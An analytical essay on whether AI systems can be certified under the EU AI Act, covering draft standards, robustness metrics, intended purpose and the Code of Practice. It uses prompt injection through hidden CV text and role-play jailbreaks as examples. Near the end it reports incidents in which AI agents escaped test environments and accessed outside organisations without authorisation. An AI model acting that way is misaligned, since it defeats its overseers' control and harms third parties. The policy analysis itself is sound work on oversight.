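In March 2024 the Court of Justice recognised an overriding public interest in the disclosure of harmonised standards, and the Commission acknowledged in its 2025 request that people may apply for access to the AI standards on that basis. Anyone should therefore be able to obtain the acceptance criteria in prEN 18282 once it becomes a harmonised standard. However, the judgment concerned standards already in force, and prEN 18282 is still a draft that the experts can change.

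## The case that a sound process is enough

A defender of the AI Act can accept that none of the draft standards contains a pass mark and that nobody can list the inputs a language model will meet, and still argue that conformity assessment is possible, because conformity never meant that a product cannot fail. A cyclist who hits a wall at 60 kilometres an hour may die in a helmet that fully conforms to EU law. The CE mark means only that the helmet absorbs enough shock in the impacts the law covers. On this view, conformity for an AI system means that the provider looked for ways the system could do harm, applied measures in line with the state of the art, tested them, recorded the results and keeps monitoring the product in use.

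Article 15 supports this reading because it requires an "appropriate" level of robustness and cybersecurity, which a provider can reach without testing every input. An outsider can also check a claim about a process. In a few days, an inspector can find out whether the provider of a CV-sorting tool knew about hidden instructions, tried several hundred, fixed the failures and kept the records. Checking that the tool will resist every possible hidden instruction would mean testing an endless set of documents.

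A helmet maker that discovers a flaw has to recall the helmets, but the provider of an online tool can fix it for every user overnight. A provider that keeps looking for weaknesses and fixing them may therefore protect people better than one that passed a difficult test once.

### Quality management and acceptable risk

The standards for this process are further along than those for robustness. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the quality management standard in July as the first published in support of the Act. According to the digital regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert, it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, and Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reported the Commission's announcement five days later. Providers can therefore already have a presumption of conformity for quality management,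 but not yet for robustness or cybersecurity.

*prEN 18286* (2025), the draft that CEN-CENELEC put out for public enquiry, shows how the process works, though the published edition may differ in detail. It defines quality as compliance with regulatory requirements, whereas ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, also includes meeting customers' expectations.

Under the draft, the provider first turns the law's general terms into requirements for its own system, including on robustness and cybersecurity. Each requirement must be clear enough to verify. The provider of the CV-sorting tool might require that hidden text change the outcome for at most one CV in 1,000. The provider then writes test plans for the intended purpose and for foreseeable misuse. The plans must describe the test conditions so that others can repeat the tests, and must contain "numerical limits, ranges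 or other suitable and verifiable measures" for accepting the results. The provider must validate the system before selling it and validate any later modifications, even those too small to require a new conformity assessment.

The process also covers components that the provider buys. The CV tool's provider must control the language model through its quality system and document how. The draft recommends that providers tell suppliers their requirements for "the absence of known vulnerabilities" and for the disclosure of future ones. Few language model developers could honestly promise that their models have no known vulnerabilities.

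After sale, the provider monitors the system for as long as anyone uses it. The provider defines what counts as a breach of its objectives, such as a single event or a number of events within a set period. When something goes wrong, it has to look for the cause, correct it and check whether its other products have the same fault. Management must also make someone responsible for following the technological state of the art where the process depends on it. A company unaware of prompt injection would have trouble showing that it had met this last requirement.

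The second standard, prEN 18228, covers how much risk to accept. The May 2026 draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The provider identifies hazards, estimates the risks, reduces them and compares the remaining risk with its own criteria for acceptable risk. The draft requires those criteria to be objective but "does not specify acceptable risk levels".

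That sentence comes almost word for word from ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, which makers of pacemakers and insulin pumps have followed for years. The approach makes sense because failures in exam scoring and credit checks harm people in different ways, and a committee that chose one number for both would get at least one of them wrong.

The risk management draft goes further than Article 15 on foreseeable misuse. Under its notes, such misuse can be intentional and includes the behaviour of all types of relevant users. The recruiter who uses a valid account to extract restricted information therefore belongs in the risk analysis, whether or not a court would call that person an unauthorised third party.

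### Controls outside the model

Language models have weaknesses that their developers cannot fully remove. *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act* (2023), by the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), argues that this need not rule out compliance, because the Act's cybersecurity requirement applies to the whole system and not directly to the model inside it. A provider can therefore assess the system's security risks and offset a weak model with measures elsewhere. The JRC was writing about the Commission's original proposal, but the final Article 15 also places its duties on systems. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, the draft cybersecurity standard that disclaims any guarantee against all attacks, similarly covers both organisational and technical solutions.

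In the CV tool, the provider could convert each document into an image and pass on only the text a human reader would see. It could also restrict the model's output to a score, and have a recruiter look at any applicant whose score doesn't seem to match their experience. Suppose the model follows 20 of every 100 hidden instructions it reads, and the conversion removes 95 of every 100 before they reach it. If the two rates are independent, about one attempt in 100 succeeds, even though the model has not changed.

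This calculation fails if an applicant learns which kind of hidden text survives the conversion and uses only that kind, because the success rate then returns to 20%. Controls outside the model reduce the risk most when the attacker cannot study them or when they limit what a successful attack can achieve. The recruiter's review can limit what an attack achieves, but only if the recruiter actually carries it out.

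The JRC said that even with such measures, compliance "may not be feasible" for some high-risk systems using emerging AI technologies. This strengthens the argument, because an honest risk assessment can then end with a decision not to sell the product.

### From the test plan to the signature

Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), has published a robustness guide that shows what the process involves inside a company. The guide came out of a pilot in which companies and authorities worked through the Act's requirements together. It is not binding, and AESIA plans to update it as the standards develop.

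AESIA divides the assessment into six steps. The provider first decides how robust the system needs to be and chooses metrics. It then plans experiments, runs them and records the results, analyses the results against the metrics, interprets them, and decides whether the system is robust enough. One of the guide's examples is software that ranks employees for promotion. Its provider chooses four properties to assess, including stability, meaning that the output changes only in a controlled way when the input varies. The design team sets a threshold for each property and prepares test data that it did not use in training. It finds no suitable method of mathematical proof, so it relies on statistical and practical tests. It stores the experiments with the model version they belong to.

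The provider also plans for incomplete records, which could unfairly lower some employees' place in the ranking. The software alerts staff to employees whose records contain less information than average and produces an alternative ranking using estimates of the missing information.

AESIA's other example is software that helps the police detect false crime reports. The provider takes equal numbers of reports labelled true and false, alters 5% of the words at random, and studies how the results change. This is a reasonable test for the faults that Article 15(4) covers, but someone trying to deceive the software would choose carefully which words to alter. AESIA covers attacks mainly in a separate cybersecurity guide.

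The provider then documents how to measure and interpret robustness, the permitted ranges for settings, inputs and outputs, and the minimum acceptable value of each metric. If the system can no longer guarantee those values, it must be possible to alert a human operator or shut the system down. The provider updates the file after every relevant modification and can check its own compliance with a questionnaire from AESIA. As the Act requires, the people responsible for the tests sign and date the reports, and the provider signs the declaration of conformity.

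The guide is weakest on what happens after a system fails its tests. AESIA tells the provider to return to whichever stage can correct the deficiency, which may mean adding protective measures, rethinking the experiments or changing how the data are collected. Changing a bad experiment can be legitimate, but a provider could also keep changing the experiment until the system passed, and its file would show the same six steps as the file of a provider that had repaired the system. AESIA also allows a team to settle some threshold values during development.

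AESIA's advice on certifying robustness is even less useful. The agency suggests considering the Hippocratic License and RAIL, but these licences only restrict how people may use software, and a provider can adopt either without testing anything.

### A trial self-certification

In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald report the results of taking a system through such a process. The system recognises emotions in faces and is based on RIOT, an art installation in which a webcam films the viewer and the plot of a film changes with the viewer's expression. They assessed the system with a catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. The catalogue works like a detailed questionnaire and has six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. They covered only reliability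 and fairness, partly for lack of time.

They first rebuilt the installation's original model. It chose the right one of four emotions for about 54% of the validation images, which looked tolerable, but its average confidence in its answers was only about 27%. Assigning equal probability to each emotion would give 25%. The entropy of its outputs, a measure of uncertainty, was 1.38, close to the maximum of about 1.39 for four options. The training data had no labels for age, sex or race, so nobody could tell whether the model treated groups differently.

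Autischer and colleagues then built a larger network, added data and labelled the faces by demographic group. Accuracy on the test images rose to 68.19%, above the 60% minimum, and confidence rose to 78.7%. The gap between men and women was 3.56 percentage points, and the largest gap between racial groups was 7.85. They concluded that the improved system met the catalogue's requirements for both dimensions. As its defenders would expect, the process exposed a defect that was not visible in the accuracy figure and led to a better product.

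The pass also depended on judgements that another assessor might have made differently. Accuracy was 45.61% for people aged 70 and over and 54.89% for blurred images, both below the minimum that applied to the average. Autischer and colleagues accepted the first figure because they found no more training data and older people were not the installation's main audience. They accepted the second because the operator can control blur. These reasons are sensible for an art installation, but Autischer and colleagues say that other uses would require a solution to the age problem before certification. The rise in confidence is also a concern if the confidence and accuracy figures describe the same test images, because the model would then be about ten points more confident than its accuracy justifies.

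They acknowledge the exercise's limits. They assessed their own system, so the assessment was not independent. The Fraunhofer catalogue is not a harmonised standard, and completing it is not the conformity procedure in the Act, so the result does not show legal compliance. The result is also little evidence of how the system would withstand attackers, because the robustness tests used darkness, noise, rotation and simulated head coverings, and the assessment left out some dimensions, including safety and security.

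A commercial provider of an emotion recognition system could not currently certify its own system. Autischer and colleagues place emotion recognition under the biometrics heading of Annex III, so the provider needs a notified body until harmonised standards or common specifications cover all the requirements.

### The same process, very different products

The main objection to relying on a sound process is that two providers can follow the same one and sell products of very different strength. Even for accuracy, which is easier to measure than resistance to attack, *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) identifies four choices that the Act leaves to the provider: which metrics to use, how to balance them, what data to measure them on and where to set the threshold.

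Their example is software that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, in photographs of moles. Suppose that 20 moles in 10,000 are melanomas. A program that labels every mole harmless is 99.8% accurate but finds no melanomas. A second program that finds 10 of the melanomas and wrongly flags 10 healthy moles is also 99.8% accurate. A third finds 19 but wrongly flags 500 healthy moles, so its accuracy is only 95%. A provider that chose accuracy as its metric would prefer the second program to the third, although the second misses ten melanomas and the third misses one. The provider would prefer the third if it instead chose recall, the share of melanomas found.

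The other choices matter as much. A provider can combine several metrics into one score, which may hide the weakest. It can test on patients who differ from those who will use the product, or include too few people from a subgroup to measure that subgroup's error rate. It can set the threshold by comparing the program with an average dermatologist or with the best one. A program that replaces specialist examinations needs to perform better than one that only supplements visits to a general practitioner.

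For robustness to attack, the provider must also choose which attacks to try, who tries them and for how long. One provider of a CV tool might copy 200 hidden instructions from the internet and accept an attack success rate of 5%. Another might hire specialists for a month and accept a rate of 0.1%. Both would have a written requirement, a repeatable test plan, a numerical limit and a signed report, and both products would carry the same CE mark.

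Defenders of the process can reply that product law is meant to set a minimum rather than rank products. Some bicycle helmets that conform protect better than others. Defenders can also cite Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, who conclude that high-risk uses vary too much for prescribed metrics and uniform thresholds to work, and who ask providers to make these choices deliberately and document them. The provider's choice isn't final, because an authority can read the file, decide that 5% was not an appropriate limit for a hiring tool and take action, with fines of up to €15 million.

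A process requirement has substance, because a provider that ignored a well-known attack, or had no reason for its limit, would not conform. But the providers of the two CV tools each set their own limit, whereas helmet makers all have to meet the same minimum. A weak limit will therefore be rejected only if someone competent reads the file and objects.

### Who reads the file

For most Annex III uses, nobody outside the company has to read it before sale. Market surveillance authorities can ask for it later, but they will usually need a reason, such as a complaint, to pick one hiring tool out of many. Successful attacks often produce no complaint, because an applicant who reached the shortlist with hidden text will keep quiet and the applicant who lost the place will not know.

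Notified bodies will examine some biometric systems and some AI in regulated products. A recital of Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 acknowledges that national preparations ran late, so it is unclear how many of these bodies will be ready. The temporary permission for bodies designated under other product laws ends in late January 2028, 18 months after the amending law entered into force.

Assessors' competence may be a harder problem than their numbers. Organisations that certify medical devices have long experience of auditing quality systems, and much of it will carry over to EN 18286. They can check that a test plan existed, that the provider followed it and that the results were within the provider's limits. Judging whether 200 copied instructions were a serious attempt to break a language model takes different knowledge, which changes as new attacks appear. An auditor who has never attacked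 a language model has little basis for telling a provider that its limits were wrong. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that outside assessors already find it difficult to evaluate the choices behind an accuracy figure, because they may have limited access and resources.

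## The case that product certification does not fit

Even a provider that chooses its tests carefully needs something definite to measure and a clear legal threshold to meet. Critics of the AI Act doubt that providers have either. They argue that robustness means something different for each product, that Article 15 leaves its main terms undefined, and that product law is the wrong model for many AI systems. Most want to repair the Act rather than abolish it.

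### Robustness of what, and to what

According to *Lost in Vagueness*, the technical report ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 describes robustness as the ability to maintain performance under any circumstances. No product can do that. A more modest definition is that a model is robust if small changes in its input cause only small changes in its output. Applying this definition requires specifying which changes count as small and which output matters. Each choice adds facts about a particular product, until the definition fits only that product.

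According to the paper, any robustness claim therefore raises two questions: what has to stay stable, and under which changes. A filter that selects videos for children should let almost nothing harmful through, even if it also blocks many harmless videos. Software that looks for shoplifters can raise some false alarms as long as it catches most thieves. A standard that required both makers to limit the fall in overall accuracy would not address the kind of error that matters most in each product.

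Even similar products can need different tests. The paper compares two neural networks that detect disease in medical images. One finds kidney cancer in microscope slides. Its researchers attacked it with six methods at three strengths each, because someone might tamper with digital slides. The other looks for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays. Its researchers trained it on images from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on American ones, because the main danger was a change of population. Both groups measured how well the network separated sick patients from healthy ones before and after the attack or change of population, but passing one test is not evidence that a network would pass the other.

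This is a problem for horizontal standards, which apply to all kinds of AI in all sectors. The JRC wanted a few horizontal requirements that would also be prescriptive and clear enough for specific uses. *Lost in Vagueness* calls this "a hardly feasible ambition".

A general-purpose model makes the problem worse. Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act*, pointed out that the proposed Act relied heavily on a system's intended purpose, although developers were building more and more systems that had none. Pouget and Zuhdi (2024), in *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act*, explain that conventional risk management standards also assume a specific use. They give the example of GPT-4, which OpenAI trained to predict the next word. People could use it to give medical advice or to run a job interview, and it would have to meet different requirements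 in each case. If nobody has chosen a use, there is no intended domain, and a tester cannot say which inputs belong in the test.

### The finished product has a purpose

The best reply is that conformity assessment applies to systems, not models. The Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends, including the context and conditions, as set out in the instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. A CV-sorting tool built on a language model has such a purpose, even though the model itself may have none. The tool's provider knows what kind of document it will read and what a good ranking looks like.

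Pouget and Zuhdi count 240 AI medical devices that carried the CE mark in Europe between 2015 and March 2020, although no standards covered AI in such devices. Over half were for radiology. Regulators could judge the devices because most did a narrow task and their makers had trained them on well-defined data.

The reply settles what has to stay stable in the CV tool, but it is less helpful on what the tool has to withstand, because a tool with a narrow purpose can still receive a wide range of inputs. A radiology device receives images from a scanner, and patients have little reason to attack it. The CV tool accepts any text an applicant can put in a document, and applicants have an obvious reason to attack it.

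Even the intended purpose of an open chat product is in doubt. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat high-risk uses as part of a system's intended purpose if the provider presents the system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude those uses. The system is then high-risk. This applies especially where such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote it.

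The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads this as, in effect, a presumption that broadly marketed multi-purpose systems are high-risk, and notes that many providers mention recruitment and human resources in their marketing. The guidelines are not binding. According to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026), the Commission consulted on them until 23 July and planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year.

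Under the draft, the provider of a chat assistant can leave its uses unrestricted. Its intended purpose then includes hiring, credit checks, exam scoring and any other Annex III use it can perform. That settles the legal classification but gives a tester very little basis for designing a robustness test, because the correct answers, likely faults and tolerable error rate differ from one use to the next. The provider would in effect need a separate robustness assessment for each use.

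Alternatively, the provider can clearly exclude high-risk uses in all its materials. *How AI's 'intended purpose' could define companies' EU regulatory burden* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that some providers were already doing this in their usage policies to reduce their exposure to regulation. If the exclusion holds, Article 15 does not apply and nobody has to certify the assistant's robustness. An employer that uses the assistant to rank applicants anyway may become the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25, because it has changed the product's purpose. The employer would then have to show that the assistant is robust, even though it did not build the assistant and does not control it.

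In one case, whether a system is classified as high-risk depends on how well a safeguard works. The European Partnership for Democracy's *Guidelines on High Risk AI systems* (2026) lists the systems that the draft excludes from the high-risk category for elections. These include general-purpose systems with sufficient safeguards, such as a chatbot that clearly replies that it cannot give voting advice. If a user can get voting advice from this chatbot by asking it to play a character in a story, the safeguard may have been insufficient and the chatbot may have been high-risk all along. But the provider judges the safeguard before any conformity assessment, and if it finds the safeguard sufficient, no assessment takes place.

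Agents are AI systems that carry out a task through a series of actions, such as searching the web, sending messages and running programs. Arthur Cox reports that the draft guidelines also cover agentic systems whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. An agent that finds candidates online, writes to them and invites the best to interviews would presumably count as a hiring system, even if each step looked harmless. A tester would know this agent's purpose, but the purpose hardly limits what the agent may read. Anyone may have written the web pages and emails it reads, and it can act on instructions hidden in them.

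*Lost in Vagueness* proposes layered standards to solve the problem. A horizontal standard would set out common terms and principles. Beneath it, a standard for each domain would list the relevant disturbances, their causes and ways to reduce them. The standards bodies would also maintain a repository of tests and benchmarks, to which providers could add new methods and their own experiences. These additions would not be binding, but they could circulate before the next official update.

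For hiring tools, such a standard could specify tests for scrambled columns and hidden text. It is harder to see what a standard for an open assistant would contain, because the assistant's domain is whatever users ask. According to the paper, current and planned robustness standards largely do not cover general-purpose models.

### What Article 15 leaves undefined

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) compares the wording of Article 15 with the terms that machine learning researchers use, and calls the Act's division between robustness and cybersecurity artificial. The EU's 2019 ethics guidelines and the Commission's 2020 white paper counted resistance to attack as part of robustness. The Commission moved it to cybersecurity in its 2021 proposal for the Act, but recital 27 of the final text still puts resilience against attempts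 to alter a system under "technical robustness".

The EU's Cybersecurity Act, by contrast, treats both accidental and deliberate threats as cybersecurity issues. This could cause confusion because a certificate under that law can serve as evidence of compliance with Article 15.

The division matters to providers because systems must be "as resilient as possible" to faults, while measures against attacks need only be appropriate. Nolte and colleagues conclude that the duty is stricter for faults. They suggest that lawmakers may have required less protection against attacks because providers have less control over attackers.

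On this reading, the provider of the CV tool has to do more about scrambled columns than about hidden instructions, even if hidden instructions do more damage. "As possible" has limits, however. The provider can take account of the system's purpose, the state of the art and the Act's other requirements, and the Act allows some risk to remain.

Nolte and colleagues also found that if a provider measures robustness by the drop in performance, the result depends on which accuracy metric it chooses. Suppose a melanoma program examines the same 10,000 moles as before, 20 of them melanomas, and never flags a healthy one. It finds 18 melanomas on clear photographs and 9 on blurred ones. Its overall accuracy falls only from 99.98% to 99.89%, so it looks very robust, but the share of melanomas it finds falls from 90% to 45%. Nolte and colleagues call for research into "robustness hacking", which means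 deliberately choosing a metric that makes a system look more robust.

The Act also requires systems to perform "consistently" throughout their "lifecycle" but defines neither word. One way to measure consistency is to see how much a metric varies over time. But if someone published a new attack, the attack success rate against the CV tool could rise from 1% to 60% overnight even though the tool had not changed. Article 15 does not make clear whether the tool's performance would still be consistent.

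It is also unclear whether a provider can count organisational controls that compensate for a weak model towards its own compliance. Paragraph 4 requires technical and organisational measures, but paragraph 5 mentions only technical solutions. A recruiter's review of suspicious scores, for example, is an organisational measure. The company that uses the tool must take such measures in line with the provider's instructions.

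For general-purpose models with systemic risk, Article 55 requires an "adequate" level of cybersecurity. In English, this could mean a lower level than the "appropriate" one in Article 15. Nolte and colleagues can see a reason for a lower level, since a model has so many uses that its specific risks are hard to identify. But the French, German, Spanish and Italian versions each use a single word for both terms (*angemessen* in German), so the difference may be an accident of the English text.

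They found a clearer difference in Chapter V, which does not explicitly require any general-purpose model to withstand unintended faults and imposes the cybersecurity duty only on models with systemic risk. The CV tool's provider must make the whole product as resilient as possible to faults, but the developer of the language model inside it has no matching duty.

Defenders of the Act can reply that the law on helmets is just as vague and works because a standard supplies the figures. Nolte and colleagues largely accept that standards can do this for AI. They ask for standards and Commission guidelines that define the required levels, explain what consistent performance means and set out how to evaluate a system and its components. They acknowledge that they have no empirical evidence yet of the difficulties providers will have. The Commission has to issue guidelines on Article 15 anyway,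 but neither guidelines nor standards can create the duty that lawmakers left out of Chapter V.

### Products that make decisions about people

The remaining objection is that even clear rules of this type would suit AI badly. Pouget and Zuhdi start with what makes a good product standard. CEN and CENELEC want requirements to be "objectively verifiable". The Commission's specifications for tests that detect infections such as HIV are precise enough to state how many experiments to run, whether experts or laypeople should administer the test, what to record and which thresholds the test must exceed.

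A committee can write a precise standard for a product that has one narrow task. For AI in general, it must either limit a precise standard to a few systems or cover all systems and leave the important choices to providers. Precise rules also go out of date faster, and Pouget and Zuhdi say a standard usually takes about three years to develop and often more than five to update.

Machine learning systems are hard to certify partly because nobody designs their internal workings part by part. Engineers can divide conventional software into simple parts, check each against its specification and then check the combination. Developers of machine learning systems have to rely on intensive testing of the system's behaviour instead. IEC 61508, an international safety standard for electronics and software, recommends against using AI in safety-critical systems because AI's functions are hard to verify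 in detail.

Kaminski and Selbst, in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, go further and question the comparison with products. In their view, the Act treats AI systems like lifts or toys when it could have treated them as bureaucratic decision-making systems. Product law allows for some harm and relies on measures such as recalls when a product turns out to be dangerous. But under EU fundamental rights law, the question is usually whether someone's right was violated, however rare such violations are.

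A system can pass a robustness test even if its failures fall mostly on one group. Suppose the CV tool wrongly rejects one applicant in 100 because of an unusual document layout, and its provider has set the limit at two. The tool passes, but if almost all the rejected applicants trained abroad, where CVs look different, the average hides possible discrimination. These applicants can complain to a market surveillance authority, but Kaminski and Selbst point out that the Act gives them no right to sue the provider or the authority. The authority may also know more about products than about rights. In Finland, Kaminski and Selbst note, it is the transport and communications agency, although some other countries chose their data protection authorities.

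Almada and Petit (2025), in *The EU AI Act*, likewise argue that the Act combines two legal traditions, product safety and fundamental rights, and can fail if it ignores the structural differences between them. They trace the difficulties to three familiar problems: technology changes faster than law, each legal framework captures only some aspects of a technology, and existing institutions shape new laws. Robustness to attack illustrates the second problem, because an assessment before sale covers the finished product but not what attackers learn afterwards.

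Product law can address some of this. The Act already requires technical documentation to give accuracy for the specific groups of people on whom the provider intends the system to be used, and a standard could require the same for robustness. The hiring tool's limit would then apply to applicants who trained abroad as well as to the average. Kaminski and Selbst also acknowledge that data protection law and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights still apply alongside the Act. They object that providers assess risks to rights themselves, while outside bodies assess many risks to safety, but lawmakers could change that procedure within the NLF by requiring a notified body to assess hiring tools.

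Lawmakers had partly accepted the critics' point by the time they passed the Act. Kaminski and Selbst recount that its drafters added the rules on general-purpose models after the release of ChatGPT and did not apply conformity assessment to those models. *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (Uuk, 2026) argues that the Commission had deliberately chosen to regulate applications, though it did not fully anticipate models that could underpin thousands of them. Uuk therefore objects to the claim that ChatGPT simply proved regulators too slow.

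Most of the critics' proposals would keep the Act's basic structure. Almada and Petit's *The EU AI Act* (2023) suggests adjustments to the Act's text and spirit. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) calls for authorities to learn quickly and systematically from applying the Act. CERRE's *AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025) would keep primary responsibility before sale with one company, such as the system's provider, but have everyone in the supply chain share accountability afterwards, when unforeseen harms appear.

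Pouget and Zuhdi make the most practical recommendations. They want standards to specify which kinds of AI and which uses they cover, and governments to hire people who can judge AI systems where the standards remain vague. They also want guidance for companies that build on someone else's model, and cite a medical software standard as a parallel. That standard requires manufacturers that use off-the-shelf software to assess the supplier's documentation and, if the documentation is inadequate, to add their own controls, risk analysis and tests. The provider of the CV tool could follow the same rule, although it can only test the language model from outside.

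Pouget and Zuhdi also write that standards committees are reluctant to decide how much risk to people's rights is acceptable, because they feel they lack the expertise and authority. Consumer and civil rights groups agree that such decisions belong in the democratic process. Pouget and Zuhdi suggest that the Commission set thresholds together with civil society. For example, a consistent 20% gap between groups' scores in job evaluations could trigger an investigation. The Commission could set limits for robustness failures in the same way.

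### If good standards existed tomorrow

Good standards would remove most of the legal uncertainty. They could set the required levels for each use, specify the metrics and define consistent performance. Lawmakers would still have to decide whether model developers should have a duty of robustness, and a court might have to decide whether a recruiter with a valid account can be an "unauthorised third party".

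The dispute about products and rights would continue, because a standard cannot give a rejected applicant a right to sue or make a committee's choice of a maximum failure rate democratic. But this dispute is about who sets the limit and what happens when a product exceeds it, and a tester can measure a hiring tool's failure rate regardless of who set the limit.

The lack of a fixed object to measure is the most serious of the three problems for certification. Standards would solve it only for products with a narrow task, and even for those products, attackers could look for inputs the standard doesn't list. For an open assistant or an agent, a standard could at best cover one use at a time. A certificate for ranking CVs would not be evidence of how the same assistant behaves when it reads a stranger's email.

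## The case for supervising models continuously instead of certifying them

Even a certificate for one narrow use describes a product only as it was on the day of the test. This hardly matters for a bicycle helmet, because the helmets on sale a year later are the same as the ones the laboratory tested, and the impacts they must withstand have not changed. The developer of a language model may replace it several times in that year, while attackers keep publishing new ways to make it fail. Supporters of continuous supervision conclude that a certificate issued before sale does not suit such a model. They would prefer a regulator that can demand the developer's evidence at any time, test the model and order changes.

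EU lawmakers largely chose continuous supervision over certification for general-purpose models. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks, but nobody certifies the result. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports the Commission's view that this duty applies "across the entire lifecycle of the model", from the start of its main training run until its retirement.

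### What the Code of Practice requires

The Act leaves the details to the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which the Commission published in July 2025. The Code's safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) covers only models with systemic risk. The drafters estimate that it applies to between 5 and 15 companies, according to their statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Safety & Security Chapter* page.

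artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) goes through the commitments one by one. A company that signs writes a framework explaining when it will test its models, how it will rank risks and which risks it will accept. Every signatory has to consider four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control over a model, cyberattacks, and large-scale manipulation of people. White text in a CV is not on the list.

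Adversarial testing is one of several methods the developer can use to evaluate a model. Whichever it chooses, the testers must try to bring out everything the model can do. A model has not passed if it fails to explain a dangerous procedure because the testers asked clumsily. The developer's safeguards, such as training the model to refuse or filtering its answers, must also withstand attack. When the developer decides whether a risk is acceptable, it must leave a safety margin in case users get round those safeguards.

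The developer must also have independent outsiders evaluate the model. The Wikipedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes exemptions if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed or if the developer looked for qualified evaluators and found none. After release, the developer must give enough outside evaluators free access to the model's most advanced versions, including some with few safeguards. The developer may not take legal action against those who test in good faith and follow rules such as responsible disclosure.

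The AI Office is working out which evaluators count as qualified and independent. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a July 2026 workshop where the Office presented 19 organisations with a system for scoring evaluators. Evaluators should know the field they test in, such as biology, and be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. This resembles the designation of notified bodies, except that no member state designates the evaluators and they issue no certificate.

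The developer has to report a disruption to critical infrastructure within two days of learning of it, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten, and other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment within fifteen. It then sends updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that.

The central document is the Model Report, which the developer must submit to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. The developer explains in the report why it considers the risks acceptable and describes foreseeable circumstances in which that reasoning would no longer hold. The report also includes five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that the AI Office can interpret the scores.

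### Who signed, and what the AI Office has done

Euronews reported in August 2025 that about 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral AI. Meta refused, arguing that the Code restricts innovation. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* also lists Anthropic as a signatory, and lists xAI as having signed only the safety and security chapter. As of January 2026, the large Chinese developers, such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, had not signed. Companies that don't sign have the same legal duties but must show another way that they meet them.

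Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand information and access to models, require developers to reduce risks, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* ranks these powers among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over frontier AI. On its AI Act help page, the European Commission says the Office prefers to start with technical discussions with developers and reserves its formal powers for cases where discussions are not enough.

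The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received one. Only developers of models with systemic risk got the additional questions on Article 55. In those questions, the Commission asked how developers protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release, according to the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. These questions cover a developer's practices rather than how often attacks on its model succeed.

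Two incidents from the summer then took up much of the Office's attention. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both companies. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), they had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office judged these insufficient. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission had asked both companies for more information, including the number of incidents and how they had changed their safety practices.

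Whether the Act covers these incidents is disputed. Lawyers point to its exemption for research and testing before a model goes on the market. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher whom Soares interviewed, calls the Act "product legislation" because it is built around concepts such as placing on the market. EU lawmakers dropped certificates for general-purpose models but kept product law's starting point, which is placement on the market, and a model can do damage before then.

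The Commission has also acknowledged that OpenAI did not submit a required report on an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. A regulator that relies on developers' reports will sometimes learn of incidents late or from someone else.

Recall is the most drastic power, and a Commission spokesman publicly raised it on 11 September, according to KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). It is less drastic for software than for helmets. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that a developer can say it has shut down one model and is now using another. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers took effect. That is a small team for testing models that thousands of people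 work on at the companies developing them, though the Office has to watch only a handful of companies.

### When a change requires a new assessment

A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after each substantial modification. Article 3 defines a substantial modification as a change after sale that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. The definition therefore depends on a change's effect rather than its size, which makes sense for software, but the effect is often hard to know.

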